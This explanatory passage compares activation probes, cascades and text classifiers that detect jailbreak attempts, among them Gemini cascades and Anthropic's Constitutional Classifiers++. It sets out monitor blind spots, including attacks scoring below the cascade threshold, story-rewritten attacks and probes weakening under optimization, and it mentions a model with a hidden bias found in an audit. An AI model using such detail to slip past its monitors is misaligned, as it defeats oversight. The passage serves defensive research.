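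The drawback is that a long prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of triggering an alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000). The long harmless prompts in the test were about this length, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82.1% of them.

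Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by combining the maximum with averaging over short stretches of text. For each window of ten tokens ending at token t, their probe computes

v̄_t = Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j

where v_j is a token's score and α_j is its attention weight. The highest window average becomes the score for the whole prompt. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the signal, and one stray token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

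The table shows the percentage of prompts that each detector got wrong.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
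| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Training on long prompts worked just as well as changing the pooling method, but training then took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they selected also used maximum-based pooling, similar to MultiMax.

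#### Comparison with prompted Gemini models

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the best probes and the larger Gemini models seem to have performed about equally well, given the wide error bars. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tested, but their full results don't support this. That probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

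Detectors with similar averages can also differ greatly on particular types of attack. The ten-token probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 20.7%. The probe's training data contained neither type, so a good result on one unfamiliar type of attack doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

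### Sending a small share of cases to a language model

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one on the cases that need a closer look. The version that Kramár and colleagues built uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the cascade treats the prompt as an attack.
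- If the score is between the two, Gemini decides.

Since the probe costs almost nothing, the total cost depends mainly on how many prompts go to Gemini. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. In one setup, it beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error again, presumably because Flash was replacing correct answers from the probe with wrong ones. The error bars for many of these settings overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

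A cascade can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes. If a new kind of attack scores below τ₁, the cascade never sends it to Gemini, even if Gemini would easily have detected it. The whole system is therefore still limited by how well the probe transfers to new kinds of attack.

#### Anthropic's combined system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

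1. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model processes the prompt and writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two raw scores into a final one, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

In the Gemini cascade, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's, whereas in this system the probe's verdict still gets slightly more than half the weight after the larger model has read the exchange.

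The probe has to score a reply before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Ordinary training would teach it to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens and giving position t in an exchange the following weight in training:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u)

where z̄_t is the averaged score. A harmless opening gets a low score and therefore little weight, while a confident false alarm gets a lot. In use, one high smoothed score is enough to send the exchange to the classifier, so this probe also looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text.

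The researchers tested the combination on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Together they did much better than either alone, while combining two text classifiers helped less. The two text classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's were with the Haiku classifier's, so the probe probably detected something the text classifiers missed.

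The table compares the final system with its predecessors. Compute use is relative to the oldest system. The third column shows how many serious weaknesses testers found per million attempts, and the last shows the share of real queries each system would have refused.

| System | Computing cost (%) | Weaknesses per million attempts | Queries refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
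| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The probe accounts for most of the reduction in computing between the last two rows. In the third system, the small classifier read all traffic and used about 77% of the computing, while the larger one read about 10% of traffic and used the rest, 6.4 points out of 27.8. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that needs almost no computing removes that 77%. The probe also escalates only 5.5% of traffic, which cuts the larger classifier's computing to about 6.4 × 5.5/10 = 3.5 points.

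The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in a trial deployment. An earlier published version had refused 0.38%, but the two systems just before the final one in the table had slightly lower rates than it does. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal, so the probe could not serve as a filter on its own.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The systems also protected different Claude models, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a large cost saving than of better security. Like other detectors, probes can become less effective when someone optimizes against them.

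### Translating activations into text

Another approach uses a language model to interpret activations. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using natural language autoencoders. The company writes that plain-language descriptions of a model's workings make unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Such a translation might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe scores one property that its developers chose in advance.

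In their auditing experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues tested a similar tool called an activation oracle, which describes activations in words. It was one of the two most useful internal tools. With it, the agent identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat and 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.
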